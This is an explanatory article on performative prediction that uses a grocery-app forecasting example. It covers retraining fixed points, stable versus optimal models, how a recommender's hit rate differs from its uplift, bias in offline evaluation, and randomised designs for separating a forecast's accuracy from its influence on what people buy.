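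The app starts with a forecast of 0.30, which was exactly right while it was hidden. Once the household sees it, the chance rises to 0.38, perhaps because any mention of oat milk is a reminder. The company retrains the model on the new orders, and the app now shows 0.38. This raises the chance to 0.428, and the next retraining raises it to 0.457. Each round removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 0.5, so after ten rounds the forecast is 0.499. At 0.5 the forecast would stop changing, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

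The app is now perfectly calibrated. It predicts that the household will buy oat milk half the time, and the household does. No one could tell from the recent orders that the household would buy it only 30 percent of the time without the app.

The correct forecast depends on how much the household trusts the display, as Palacio-Vera's remark implies. If the household gave the display half as much weight, so that R(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p, the correct forecast would be about 0.29.

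The company can calculate the fixed point without waiting ten rounds or knowing R beforehand. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a retraining model that includes the oat-milk rule as a simple case, and proves that three successive forecasts are enough to calculate R, the strength of the feedback. The oat-milk forecast rose by 0.08 and then by 0.048, so R = 0.048/0.08 = 0.6. Subtracting the feedback from the second forecast gives the fixed part, 0.38 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.2, so the fixed point is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

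Hardt notes that this shortcut fails when the environment changes between rounds. Suppose a price cut raises the fixed part from 0.2 to 0.25 between the two retrainings. The third forecast is then 0.478, the ratio is 0.098/0.08, and the company estimates the feedback at about 1.2, twice its true strength. The method also never recovers the original 0.30, because the fixed part of 0.2 is the chance of a purchase when the app displays "0 percent", which is not the same as displaying nothing.

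### One household, two possible habits

The oat-milk rule has a single fixed point, so every starting forecast leads to it. Other responses have several. Suppose the household ignores low forecasts for wine and takes high ones as a sign that wine is a regular purchase. Its chance of buying wine is 0.1 for any forecast up to 0.3, rises in a straight line to 0.9 at a forecast of 0.7, and stays at 0.9 above that.

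This R has fixed points at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Near 0.5 the line has a slope of 2, so each retraining doubles the forecast's distance from 0.5. A forecast that starts at 0.49 goes to 0.48, 0.46, 0.42, 0.34, 0.18 and then 0.10. One that starts at 0.51 reaches 0.90 in the same six steps. A starting difference of two percentage points therefore determines whether the household ends up buying wine in one order out of ten or nine out of ten.

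The app would probably base a new customer's first forecast on the average of similar households. Two identical people could then develop opposite habits because the app first grouped them with different households.

Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either outcome, although one might be better for the household's health. The app is perfectly calibrated at both 0.1 and 0.9, and its expected Brier score is 0.09 in both cases.

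### Stable models and optimal models

A real app uses one model with many adjustable parameters, written θ, to make forecasts for everyone. Perdomo and colleagues extended the 1954 question to such models using what they call the distribution map. For each θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of data that arises once the company uses that model. The data include outcomes, such as purchases, and the features that the model takes as input, which people may also change. A loan applicant, for instance, might close a credit card to improve a score.

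Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data with distribution D, where the loss could be the Brier score. In this notation, a model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties a company might want in a model. A model is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss. Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so it is the counterpart of a fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce.

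In the oat milk example, the two differ completely. With the Brier score as the loss, the performative risk of showing a forecast of p is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

| Forecast | Chance of buying | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, hidden | 30 percent | 0.21 |
| 0 percent, shown | 20 percent | 0.20 |
| 30 percent, shown | 38 percent | 0.242 |
| 50 percent, shown | 50 percent | 0.25 |
| 100 percent, shown | 80 percent | 0.20 |

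The stable forecast of 50 percent is exactly right, but it has the worst score of any forecast the app could show because showing it makes the household as unpredictable as possible. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent score best, even though each is wrong by 20 points, because they push the household towards consistent behaviour.

Influence doesn't always make the stable and optimal models differ so much. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups of people, to which we can add numbers. Without any influence, one group has a 70 percent chance of the outcome and the other 30 percent. With moderate feedback, the stable model correctly predicts 75 and 25 percent. The optimal model predicts about 83 and 17 percent, while the true chances are about 77 and 23. Its predictions exaggerate the difference between the groups, and its score is only slightly better, at 0.183 against 0.188.

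A stable model is much easier to recognise than an optimal one. To check for stability, a company can collect data while its model is in use, retrain, and see whether the model changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to confirm a model is optimal, the company has to know how well every other model would predict the behaviour that model would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. The comparison fits the oat-milk app because its orders contain no hint that a different display would score better.

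### Why retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model under a condition on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between the data is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
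- Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best model.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can tilt the slope of the loss.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β.

Suppose the company moves its model by a distance d. People's responses shift the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, the best model for the new data lies at most βεd/γ from the previous one. Each round's movement is therefore at most εβ/γ times the last. If that ratio is below 1, the movements shrink geometrically towards zero, and all starting models converge to the same final model.

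With the squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that the sensitivity ε is below 1. It is 0.6 for oat milk, which is why each round reduced the remaining distance to 60 percent of its previous size. It is 2 in the steep part of the wine example, so the theorem does not apply there.

The curvature of the loss matters even when people hardly respond to a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line in the model's parameter, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Any slope in that line puts the best parameter at one end of the range. The data then change in response and reverse the slope, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 indefinitely, however small the sensitivity.

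The theorem guarantees a stable model, but that model may not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. If people respond very weakly, this distance is small and a stable model is nearly as good as an optimal one. In the oat milk example, the bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, which is about the largest distance possible when one of the two forecasts is 50 percent.

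### Learning and steering

A company can lower its performative risk in two ways: it can predict existing behaviour better, or it can produce behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them with a formula. Let φ be the model in use now and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on present behaviour, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in that loss when people change their behaviour in response to the new model. Steering means making the bracket negative, so that the loss falls because people's behaviour has changed.

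Once the oat-milk app has settled at 50 percent, the household buys oat milk half the time and the forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the company showed "100 percent" instead, the new forecast would score 0.50 against the household's present behaviour (the learning term). But seeing it would raise the chance of a purchase to 0.80, which would change the score by −0.30 (the steering term), bringing it to 0.20. The new forecast would therefore score worse than the current one on past orders but better after launch.

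Ordinary retraining works only on the first term. In each round, the company fits a model to the data that the previous model produced and ignores how people will respond to the new one. Retraining still moved the household from 30 percent to 50. A tool can therefore change behaviour a good deal without anyone intending the change or any part of the system optimising for it. This does not show whether a system would act to lower the second term.

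The formula is true by arithmetic, since it adds and subtracts the same quantity, but its result depends on the choice of φ. If φ and θ are both the stable oat-milk model, the bracket is zero even though the app has influenced the user, because the comparison starts from behaviour the app has already changed. Using hidden forecasts as the baseline avoids this problem.

### Strong and sudden responses

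The retraining theorem assumes that people respond weakly and smoothly to forecasts, but often they, or the institutions that act on the forecasts, do neither. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff, so R is not continuous and the 1954 theorem does not apply.

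A household can do the same on a small scale. Suppose it buys oat milk whenever the app puts the chance of that purchase below 50 percent, and otherwise doesn't. No forecast is then correct, and retraining moves the forecast from 0 to 100 percent and back indefinitely.

Recent work avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that calibrated forecasts can always be achieved for outcomes within a fixed range, however abruptly people respond, and gives an efficient way to find them. An algorithm tracks its past errors on similar cases and chooses each new forecast so that those errors would balance out. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the algorithm's past prediction rules at random for each new forecast. The forecaster doesn't need to know R, which removes the difficulty that Palacio-Vera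 raised.

Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for stability. It applies to any learning algorithm with "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. A random mixture of the models such an algorithm produces is stable, however people respond to the predictions. But a single stable model can be impossible to find, or so hard to find that no efficient method is known.

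Randomising doesn't make these forecasts very informative. An app might show the threshold household 49 percent in half of the weeks and 51 percent in the other half. The household buys oat milk half the time, so the forecasts look almost perfect on average. But it buys every time it sees 49 and never when it sees 51. Anyone who knew this could predict each order with certainty from the screen, but the app's own forecasts are no better than a coin toss. The guarantees allow this because they compare the mixture only with fixed models, or apply only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

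Perdomo gives a milder example in which calibrated forecasts score much worse than uncalibrated ones. The chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50 percent, and one point lower for forecasts above that. A forecaster can achieve calibration by mixing forecasts of 50 percent with forecasts just above it, but the expected Brier score is then about 0.25, where lower is better. Always forecasting 0 would give an expected score of 0.01.

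Mixtures also take time to find, because a company has to use a model to learn how people respond to it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice", and reduce the number of models a company has to try when that assumption is dropped. The number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and only slowly with the precision required. A platform that can launch a few dozen versions a year could manage this for a model with a dozen parameters, but a neural network with two million parameters would need millions of launches. Farina and Perdomo also show that if the loss isn't convex, even approximately stable mixtures may not exist, and the losses of neural networks generally aren't convex in their parameters.

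Hardt deals with strong influence differently, by adding a penalty for large predictions. His example is a video platform that promotes videos with long predicted watch times. Suppose visitors would watch a video for 2 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 more. With ordinary retraining, the forecasts keep growing, from 2 minutes to 5, 9.5, 16.25 and so on. A suitable penalty halves each new forecast, so the forecasts settle at 4 minutes. Visitors then watch for 8 minutes, twice as long as predicted.

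The penalty therefore makes the forecasts more stable but less accurate. Hardt argues that the settled forecasts are still proportional to each video's own appeal. This holds if promotion works equally well for all the videos. But a duller video, worth 1 minute on its own appeal but gaining 1.8 minutes for each predicted minute, would settle at a forecast of 5 and outrank the better one.

### When the same forecast has a different effect next year

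In their basic framework, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same behaviour, no matter how people behaved before. In the wine example, a household that had bought wine in nine orders out of ten for three years would drop to one in ten in the first week that the app showed 10 percent, because its purchases depend only on the current forecast. A real habit would presumably last longer, so it might be easier for an app to create a habit than to undo one.

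Several extensions let behaviour depend on earlier models as well as the current one. Farina and Perdomo's stability result holds even when the data depend on the whole history of models. But a company that knows its mixture is stable still doesn't know how much of the household's behaviour comes from forecasts the household saw years ago.

People also change for reasons unrelated to the app, such as a child giving up dairy or a cheaper brand appearing. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the distribution map to change over time, and compares the forecaster with a moving series of stable or optimal models rather than a fixed one. Hardt finds that under his model the influence of the starting forecast still fades, as long as the feedback stays weak enough. Two oat-milk apps with starting forecasts of 30 and 90 percent would differ by less than half a percentage point after ten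 rounds, even if the household's tastes kept shifting.

Trust may change too. In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and colleagues (2024) in which a forecaster loses its audience's trust by making inaccurate predictions. For a shopping app, it seems just as likely that accurate predictions would increase trust. Suppose the oat-milk forecast has settled at a correct 50 percent, and after a long run of correct forecasts the household raises the weight it gives the display from 0.6 to 0.7. The chance of a purchase rises to 55 percent, so the forecast is wrong again, and retraining moves it towards 67 percent.

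## What does a high hit rate show once users have seen the forecast?

A high hit rate shows that the household bought what the app listed, but not whether it would have bought those things anyway. An app can get the same score by correctly predicting what the household would have bought without the list, by influencing what it buys, or by doing both.

### Four groups of items

Imagine that the same week could happen twice, once with the list on the screen and once with the list hidden. Sato, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders*, sort recommended items by what the shopper would do in each case. This gives four groups. Suppose the Friday list of 20 items divides as follows:

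| What the household does | Items on the list | Purchases if shown | Purchases if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys either way (milk) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Buys only if shown (washing powder it would have forgotten) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Buys only if not shown (crisps it is embarrassed about) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buys in neither case | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 9 |

The hit rate is 75 percent (15 of 20) when the app shows the list and 45 percent (9 of 20) when it doesn't, an uplift of 30 percentage points.

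Suppose a rival app scores 70 percent when its list is shown and 65 percent when it is hidden. The list might contain 13 items that the household buys whether or not it sees the list, one that it buys only after seeing it, and six that it doesn't buy at all. The Friday app's usual score is five points higher, but the rival correctly predicts 13 items that the household would buy without seeing a list, compared with the Friday app's nine. The rival scores lower because its list has less influence on what the household buys.

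Nobody can observe the four groups directly, because in any one week the household either sees the list or doesn't. Even both hit rates together aren't enough to work out the size of each group. Rates of 75 and 45 percent would also result if the household bought four items either way, 11 only if shown the list and five only if not shown it. The list would then change 16 decisions instead of eight, but the uplift would still be 30 points, because it is a net figure in which opposite effects cancel out.

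The answer also depends on how long the comparison runs. If the list prompts the household to buy coffee this Friday instead of next Friday, a one-week comparison will count the coffee as something the household buys only if it sees the list. Over a month, the household may buy no more coffee than it would have without the list.

### Three questions behind one number

An accuracy figure might answer any of three questions, and the two apps compare differently on each:

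| Question | Friday app | Rival app |
|---|---|---|
| What would the household buy untold? | 45% correct | 65% correct |
| What will the household buy once told? | 75% correct | 70% correct |
| What does the tool change? | +30 points | +5 points |

Which figure matters depends on who is using it. A warehouse manager deciding how much washing powder to stock needs to know what households will order after seeing their lists, so 75 percent is the right figure, even if the lists influenced the orders. A household that reads the list as a description of its own habits should look at the 45 percent, because the 75 percent doesn't show how well the app predicts what customers would have bought anyway. A company deciding whether the feature is worth building needs the 30-point difference.

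Calibration doesn't reveal the difference. Suppose the Friday app displays "75 percent" beside every item and the rival displays "70 percent". The household buys 15 of the Friday app's items or 14 of the rival's, so both apps are perfectly calibrated. The Friday app also has the better Brier score, at 0.19 against 0.21. If both apps had recorded the same probabilities without showing them, the Friday app would have scored 0.34 and the rival 0.23, a much better score for the rival.

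Recall, the share of the household's purchases that were on the list, has the same problem. If the household always orders exactly 20 items, anything extra it buys from the list replaces something else, and recall equals the hit rate, 75 percent for the Friday app and 70 percent for the rival. If the household instead adds the extra items to its usual 20, recall is 15/26 = 58 percent for the Friday app and 14/21 = 67 percent for the rival, which happens to put the rival ahead. But the Friday app's recall would have been 45 percent with the list hidden, and you can't tell from the 58 percent that the list caused the increase.

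### Why sellers care about uplift

Researchers who build recommender systems noticed this problem partly because it costs sellers money. Sato, Singh and colleagues give the example of a list that has a perfect hit rate but adds no sales, because the shopper would have bought every item anyway. Another list in their example has a hit rate of 50 percent but increases sales.

Sato (2020), in *Optimization and Explanation of Recommenders to Increase the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, constructs four lists of ten items to show that a list with a higher hit rate can do less for sales. The lists' hit rates on past orders are 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Recommending every item on a list would have changed the shop's sales by +4, +2, 0 and −2 items respectively.

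Those lists are invented, but Sato found a similar pattern in a grocery retailer's data on 1,760 shoppers and 905 product categories. The data recorded purchases and the products featured in a weekly mailer, which Sato treated as recommendations. On lists of 30, a model trained to predict purchases had a hit rate of 16.0 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for a model trained for uplift. On lists of ten, however, the estimated uplift was 6.4 points for the first model and 24.8 points for the second.

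Sato's breakdown of the recommended items explains the reversal. Shoppers bought about 28 percent of the accuracy-trained model's recommendations when the items were in that week's mailer and 21 percent when they were not. For the uplift-trained model, the figures were about 25 and 2 percent. The accuracy-trained model recommended things that many people would buy without the mailer. Its most frequent recommendations included milk, soft drinks, shredded cheese and white bread. The uplift-trained model often recommended things like microwave meals and chilled pasta sauce, which people may buy on impulse.

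A mailer is a poor proxy for a personal forecast. Retailers also often discount the products they feature, so lower prices may explain some of the uplift. The retailer didn't choose those products at random, and when Sato adjusted for how likely each product was to be featured, the estimates fell to 3.9 and 17.3 points. The uplift-trained model still did much better, although the size of the gap is uncertain.

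Accuracy and uplift don't always conflict so sharply. In *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation*, Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020) used the same retailer's data to simulate shoppers, so the true effect of every recommendation was known. When the training data came from a shop that recommended products in the mailer's pattern, the top ten items from a standard model trained for accuracy had an average uplift of 2.9 points, compared with 8.3 for a model designed for uplift. When the shop already recommended items that matched each shopper's tastes, the averages were 12.0 and 14.1 points.

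Knowing people's tastes can also make recommendations more influential. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) studied two million Netflix users. It compared how likely users are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. The paper attributes 51.3 percent of the gap to the targeted users' existing interest in the title, and 6.8 percent to the boost that a recommendation would give with any viewer. The other 41.9 percent arose because recommendations had a larger effect on the users Netflix chose. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and most of the researchers worked at Netflix, but a randomised experiment supported the model's predictions of how viewers switch between titles. If the estimates are roughly right, much of Netflix's influence over its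 users comes from its knowledge of them.

Recommendations in an online shop may cause fewer clicks than they appear to. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used sudden surges of interest in particular products to estimate how many clicks on recommended items would have happened anyway. Even under assumptions that favoured the recommender, only about a quarter of the clicks were due to the recommendations. The rest were "convenience clicks" by people who would have reached the product some other way.

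A seller's ideal list would contain 20 items that the household buys only if it sees the list, giving a hit rate of 100 percent when shown and zero when hidden. A forecaster's ideal list would contain 20 items that the household buys either way, so it would score 100 percent in both cases. The hit rate after the household has seen the list can't distinguish the two, because items bought only because of the list count as hits, even though they would have been misses had it been hidden. High uplift therefore benefits a seller but weakens any claim to have foreseen the purchases.

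A shop's hit rate will probably fall if it chooses recommendations for uplift instead of accuracy. Sato, Takemori and colleagues warn that purchases of recommended items may fall even as total purchases rise, because the shop stops recommending things people would buy anyway. A manager who judged the new system by its hit rate might scrap it even though total purchases had risen.

### Old orders as a test

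*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that the offline test is still the dominant evaluation method in research. Researchers withhold part of a log of past behaviour and check how well a new model predicts it. The people in the log never saw the new model's forecasts, but if an older tool was running at the time, as may have happened in Picnic's test, that tool's influence is already in the data.

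Without a list, the household that always orders 20 items would buy nine of the items the Friday app would have listed and 11 others. With the list, it buys 15 listed items and only five of those 11 others. Suppose two new models are tested on the order placed with the list. One correctly predicts all 20 items the household would have bought without the list, but only 13 are in this order: eight of the nine listed items and the five others. Its hit rate is 65 percent. The other model is a copy of the Friday app and scores 75 percent, so the test ranks it higher.

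This reversal depends on the listed items replacing others in the order. If the household simply adds them, the perfect model gets 19 of its 20 items right and outscores the copy. The copy still scores 75 percent, whereas it would have scored 45 percent on orders from a household that had never seen the app.

*Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems* (2014) describes the same mechanism, in which a live algorithm's recommendations trigger clicks and purchases that make the recommended items very easy to predict. According to *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015), a live algorithm's offline score tends to rise over time. The standard test also overrates algorithms similar to the live one and underrates very different ones. A company could easily mistake the rising score for a better understanding of its customers.

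Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) show in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* how a few heavily promoted items can decide such a test. They compared two models on 200,018 film ratings from the MovieLens website, using a ranking score where higher is better. One model scored higher on the standard test, 0.373 to 0.369. They then split the ratings by how likely the website was to have shown each film to its users. The same model scored 0.695 against 0.418 on the most exposed 1 percent of the ratings, but 0.339 against 0.350 on the other 99 percent. When they weighted the two parts by size, the other model came out ahead.

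The title is slightly misleading, because in a true Simpson's paradox every subgroup favours one option while the total favours the other, and here the subgroups disagree. The MovieLens data also can't show which model is better, because they don't include ratings of randomly chosen films. Jadidinejad and colleagues found stronger evidence in a music dataset and a coat dataset, in which people had rated some randomly chosen items. They ranked 104 models by each method. Their weighted test agreed with the ranking from the random items better than the standard test did, by 14 percent for music and 40 percent for coats.

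### What happens after many rounds

Each time a company retrains its model on new orders, it repeats this contamination. Researchers have little access to companies' data, so they mostly study the long-run effects by simulation.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, built a simulation from the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the music listening of 366 others. Each simulated user picks an item from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The researchers retrain the recommender at regular intervals on everything the users have chosen.

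When Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed in their simulation and followed users over time, each user's consumption became less varied under every recommender the researchers tested. Comparing users only at the end of the simulation can suggest the opposite, because those with higher adoption rates may appear to have more varied consumption, as if recommendations had broadened their tastes. The researchers did not test whether the narrowing over time made users easier to predict, but it seems likely, since each user was choosing among fewer things.

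Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, go further and assume that simulated users have no preferences among the items recommended to them. In each of 50 rounds, every user receives a personal list of 30 items, picks one at random and usually rates it highly. The researchers then add the ratings to the data and retrain the model. Each new rating therefore depends on which 30 items the model recommended and on chance.

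Accuracy nevertheless tended to rise over the rounds. Holzleitner and colleagues expected this because the models had more data to learn from. However, the test data also came increasingly from the recommendation lists. In one dataset, from the review site Epinions, users began with about 35 ratings each and gained 50 more, so nearly three fifths of the final ratings came from the simulation. The test therefore partly measured how well a model could predict choices that its earlier versions had offered. Almost all the algorithms also concentrated their recommendations on fewer items over time.

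Real people have preferences, and Holzleitner and colleagues caution that the feedback may be weaker or stronger in practice. They also describe an earlier simulation by Zhang and colleagues in which heavier reliance on recommendations led to smaller gains in accuracy over time. Rising accuracy is weak evidence that a recommender is learning people's tastes, because accuracy can rise even when users choose from its lists at random.

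### Existing users and new ones

Companies often test a tool on existing users before offering it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how wrong such a test can be when both the existing users and the wider population react to the forecasts. They prove upper limits on the gap between a model's error on the people it learned from and its error on the wider population.

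In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues call the result an "empirical echo chamber". In their example, a company tests a route-planning app in San Francisco, where drivers trust it and behave as it predicts. The company then launches the app across the Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite. The app looks accurate during the test because its users make its predictions come true, but it fails after the launch.

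The Friday app's score would fall sharply if new users merely ignored its list. With the same tastes as the existing household, they would buy nine of the 20 items instead of 15. Existing users of a shopping app may well be unusually willing to follow its list, since people who find the list useless tend to stop using the app.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. The upper limit on the error has one part that shrinks as the sample grows, as in ordinary statistics, and another that depends on the largest share of people whose data change in response to the predictions in any round. If 10 percent of users respond, the second part is no smaller with a million users than with a thousand. It also grows with repeated retraining, exponentially if the responses are strong enough. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing people and learning about them.

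German employment records illustrate the limit. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training may help those people find work. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816, or about 3 percent, had some change in their records within 14 days. With 95 percent confidence, the model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30, on a scale where always forecasting 50 percent scores about 0.69. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of that 0.30, and people's possible responses accounted for 0.29.

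The limit covers the worst case, so the real gap could be much smaller. The records don't include any predictions that job centres made, so the changes may not have been responses to a forecast. The proof assumes that small changes in a model have limited effects on behaviour, which rules out the sudden jumps that occur at a cutoff. Accuracy among existing users therefore can't rule out that new users usually defy forecasts, but the result doesn't show that they do.

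The theory suggests trusting the first model with new users, because the model fitted before anyone had responded to its predictions has the tightest guarantee. Later data are still useful for estimating how strongly people respond. For a grocery app, this would mean keeping the model trained on orders from before the company launched the list, even if later versions have higher hit rates.

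## How can accuracy and influence be measured separately?

The most reliable way to separate accuracy from influence is to make a forecast for every shopping trip but hide it on a random share of them. The hit rate on hidden trips measures how well the app predicts, and the difference in hit rate between shown and hidden trips is the uplift, the effect of showing the forecast. Companies that won't hide forecasts can instead add small random errors to them, reanalyse old records or look for changes in the data, but these methods are weaker. Outsiders can run some of these experiments without the company's help.

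### Hiding the forecast at random

Suppose the app forecasts one item per trip. Before each of 10,000 trips, it records its forecast, then randomly shows it to the household or hides it. On the 1,000 trips where the forecast is hidden, households buy the item 450 times, or 45 percent. On the 9,000 trips where it is shown, they buy the item 6,750 times, or 75 percent, which is an uplift of 30 percentage points.

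Paydays, holidays and price cuts can't explain the gap, because chance spreads them evenly over both kinds of trip. What remains is sampling error. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/1,000 + 0.75 × 0.25/9,000) ≈ 0.016

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side, so the uplift is 30 points, plus or minus about 3. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of trips with hidden forecasts. If the company hid half the forecasts instead of a tenth, the margin would shrink to just under 2 points, but 5,000 trips would go without a list instead of 1,000.

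The company has to hide everything the forecast controls. If an app like Picnic's removed the list but kept ranking products with the same model, households would still see the predicted items first, and the "hidden" hit rate would include some influence. The method also assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect other people. That is reasonable for groceries but not for traffic, where drivers who see the forecast can change road conditions for those who don't.

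### Earlier lists still have an effect

The margin of 3 points holds only if the 10,000 trips are independent, but they might come from 200 households that made 50 trips each. Fifty trips by a household that ignores every list reveal little about how other households respond. If the uplift varies between households with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin for shoppers in general grows to about 4 points.

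A bigger problem is that earlier lists can still affect what a household buys when the app hides today's. A household that has read the list every Friday for a year may have picked up a habit of buying wine, and may buy it even when the list is hidden. The trial would count this as a purchase the app only predicted, although earlier lists helped cause it. The error can also go the other way, because a household that has stopped keeping its own list may forget washing powder when the app's list is hidden. This makes the uplift larger than it would be for a household that had never relied on the app.

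To measure these slower effects, the company has to withhold the list from some households for months. New customers are best for this, since existing ones have already seen many lists. The company also has to fix the forecasts for both groups in advance, using orders from before the trial. If it kept retraining the app on each household's latest orders, the app would learn to predict wine for the household that had acquired the habit and leave it out for the household that hadn't. Both forecasts could be right, and the company couldn't tell from the hit rates that the list had changed what one household buys.

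Suppose that after six months the held-out households buy 35 percent of the items on these fixed forecasts. The other households buy 45 percent on days when the app hides the list and 75 percent on days when the app shows it. Seeing the list that day then accounts for 30 percentage points, and earlier lists account for another 10.

Holding out whole households makes the estimates much less precise. With 20 of the 200 households held out, and a correlation of 0.1 between any two trips by the same household, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9. The margin of error grows by the square root of that factor, from 3 points to nearly 8, so a lasting effect of 10 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Recruiting more households helps more than following the same ones for longer. If 2,000 households made five trips each, the margin would be under 4 points.

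People also drop out of long trials. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, and kept each participant in the same group for the whole experiment. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed it. Of these, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it on 10 January. If one version of a feed drives away more people than another, the people who remain in each group are no longer comparable. A shop running its own trial should have less trouble with this, because held-out customers don't have to install anything and may not know they are missing a list.

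### Hiding single items

An app can also hide individual items instead of whole lists. It could pick 22 items for the Friday list, drop two at random so that every household still gets 20, and compare how often households buy an item when it is listed and when it is not. However, a household that relies on the list may assume it doesn't need a missing item, so this comparison can give a larger uplift than hiding the whole list would.

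*Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2021) uses a version of this idea to find out which of two models has more influence. The usual approach, an A/B test, gives each model to a different group of customers. If the company counts only purchases of recommended items, the count includes things people would have bought anyway. Counting all purchases removes this bias, but the result is very noisy because some people buy more than others.

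In Sato's method, both models propose ten items for the same customer, and the app shows ten drawn at random from the combined set. The purchases of each model's items when shown and when left out give an estimate of that model's uplift. Some items may have a better chance of appearing, for instance because both models proposed them, so the method weights each purchase. Let Y be 1 if the customer buys the item, Z be 1 if the app shows it, and p be the probability of showing it. The estimated uplift is the average of

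ZY/p − (1 − Z)Y/(1 − p)

Suppose the app shows an item on 300 out of 400 occasions, so p is 0.75. Customers buy it 150 times when they see it and 20 times when they don't. The formula gives (150/0.75 − 20/0.25)/400 = 0.30, which matches the difference between the two purchase rates, 50 and 20 percent. The weights matter when the company combines items with different chances of appearing. In one of Sato's comparisons, leaving them out raised the estimated gap between two models from 2.1 points to 4.3.

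Sato tested the method on simulated shoppers based on grocery data. Of three models, the one with the highest hit rate when shown (18.7 percent) had the lowest uplift (3.0 points), while the one with the highest uplift (5.1 points) had a hit rate of 13.6 percent. An A/B test that counted all purchases needed about 30 times as many users as the mixed lists did to choose the better model just as reliably.

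That work does not test the method with real shoppers, and the method assumes that listing one product doesn't affect sales of another. Two brands of coffee would break this assumption. If a household buys the listed brand instead of the unlisted one, the listed brand gains a sale and the unlisted one loses one, and the method overstates the uplift of both.

### Changing the forecast by a random amount

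An app that displays probabilities can randomise the numbers it shows. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013), the system secretly adds a small random amount, called noise, to each prediction before publishing it. If the noise in today's prediction helps explain tomorrow's prediction, the system must be influencing its own data, because nothing else could connect the two.

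In the simplest case, the strength of the feedback is a slope:

β = Cov(next prediction, noise)/Var(noise)

The same calculation works with purchases in place of the next prediction. The household from the earlier example buys oat milk with probability 0.2 + 0.6p when the app displays p. If the app displays 45 or 55 percent at random instead of 50, the household buys oat milk 47 percent of the time after the lower number and 53 percent after the higher one. A 10-point difference in the display changes the purchase rate by 6 points, so β is 0.6.

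Estimating β takes more data when the noise is smaller. For a purchase with a probability near one half, estimating β to within 0.1 takes about 38,000 trips with noise of 5 points and about 9,600 with noise of 10 points. But more noise also makes the published predictions worse (*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, 2015). If nobody reacts to a forecast, noise of 5 points adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, and noise of 10 points adds 0.01.

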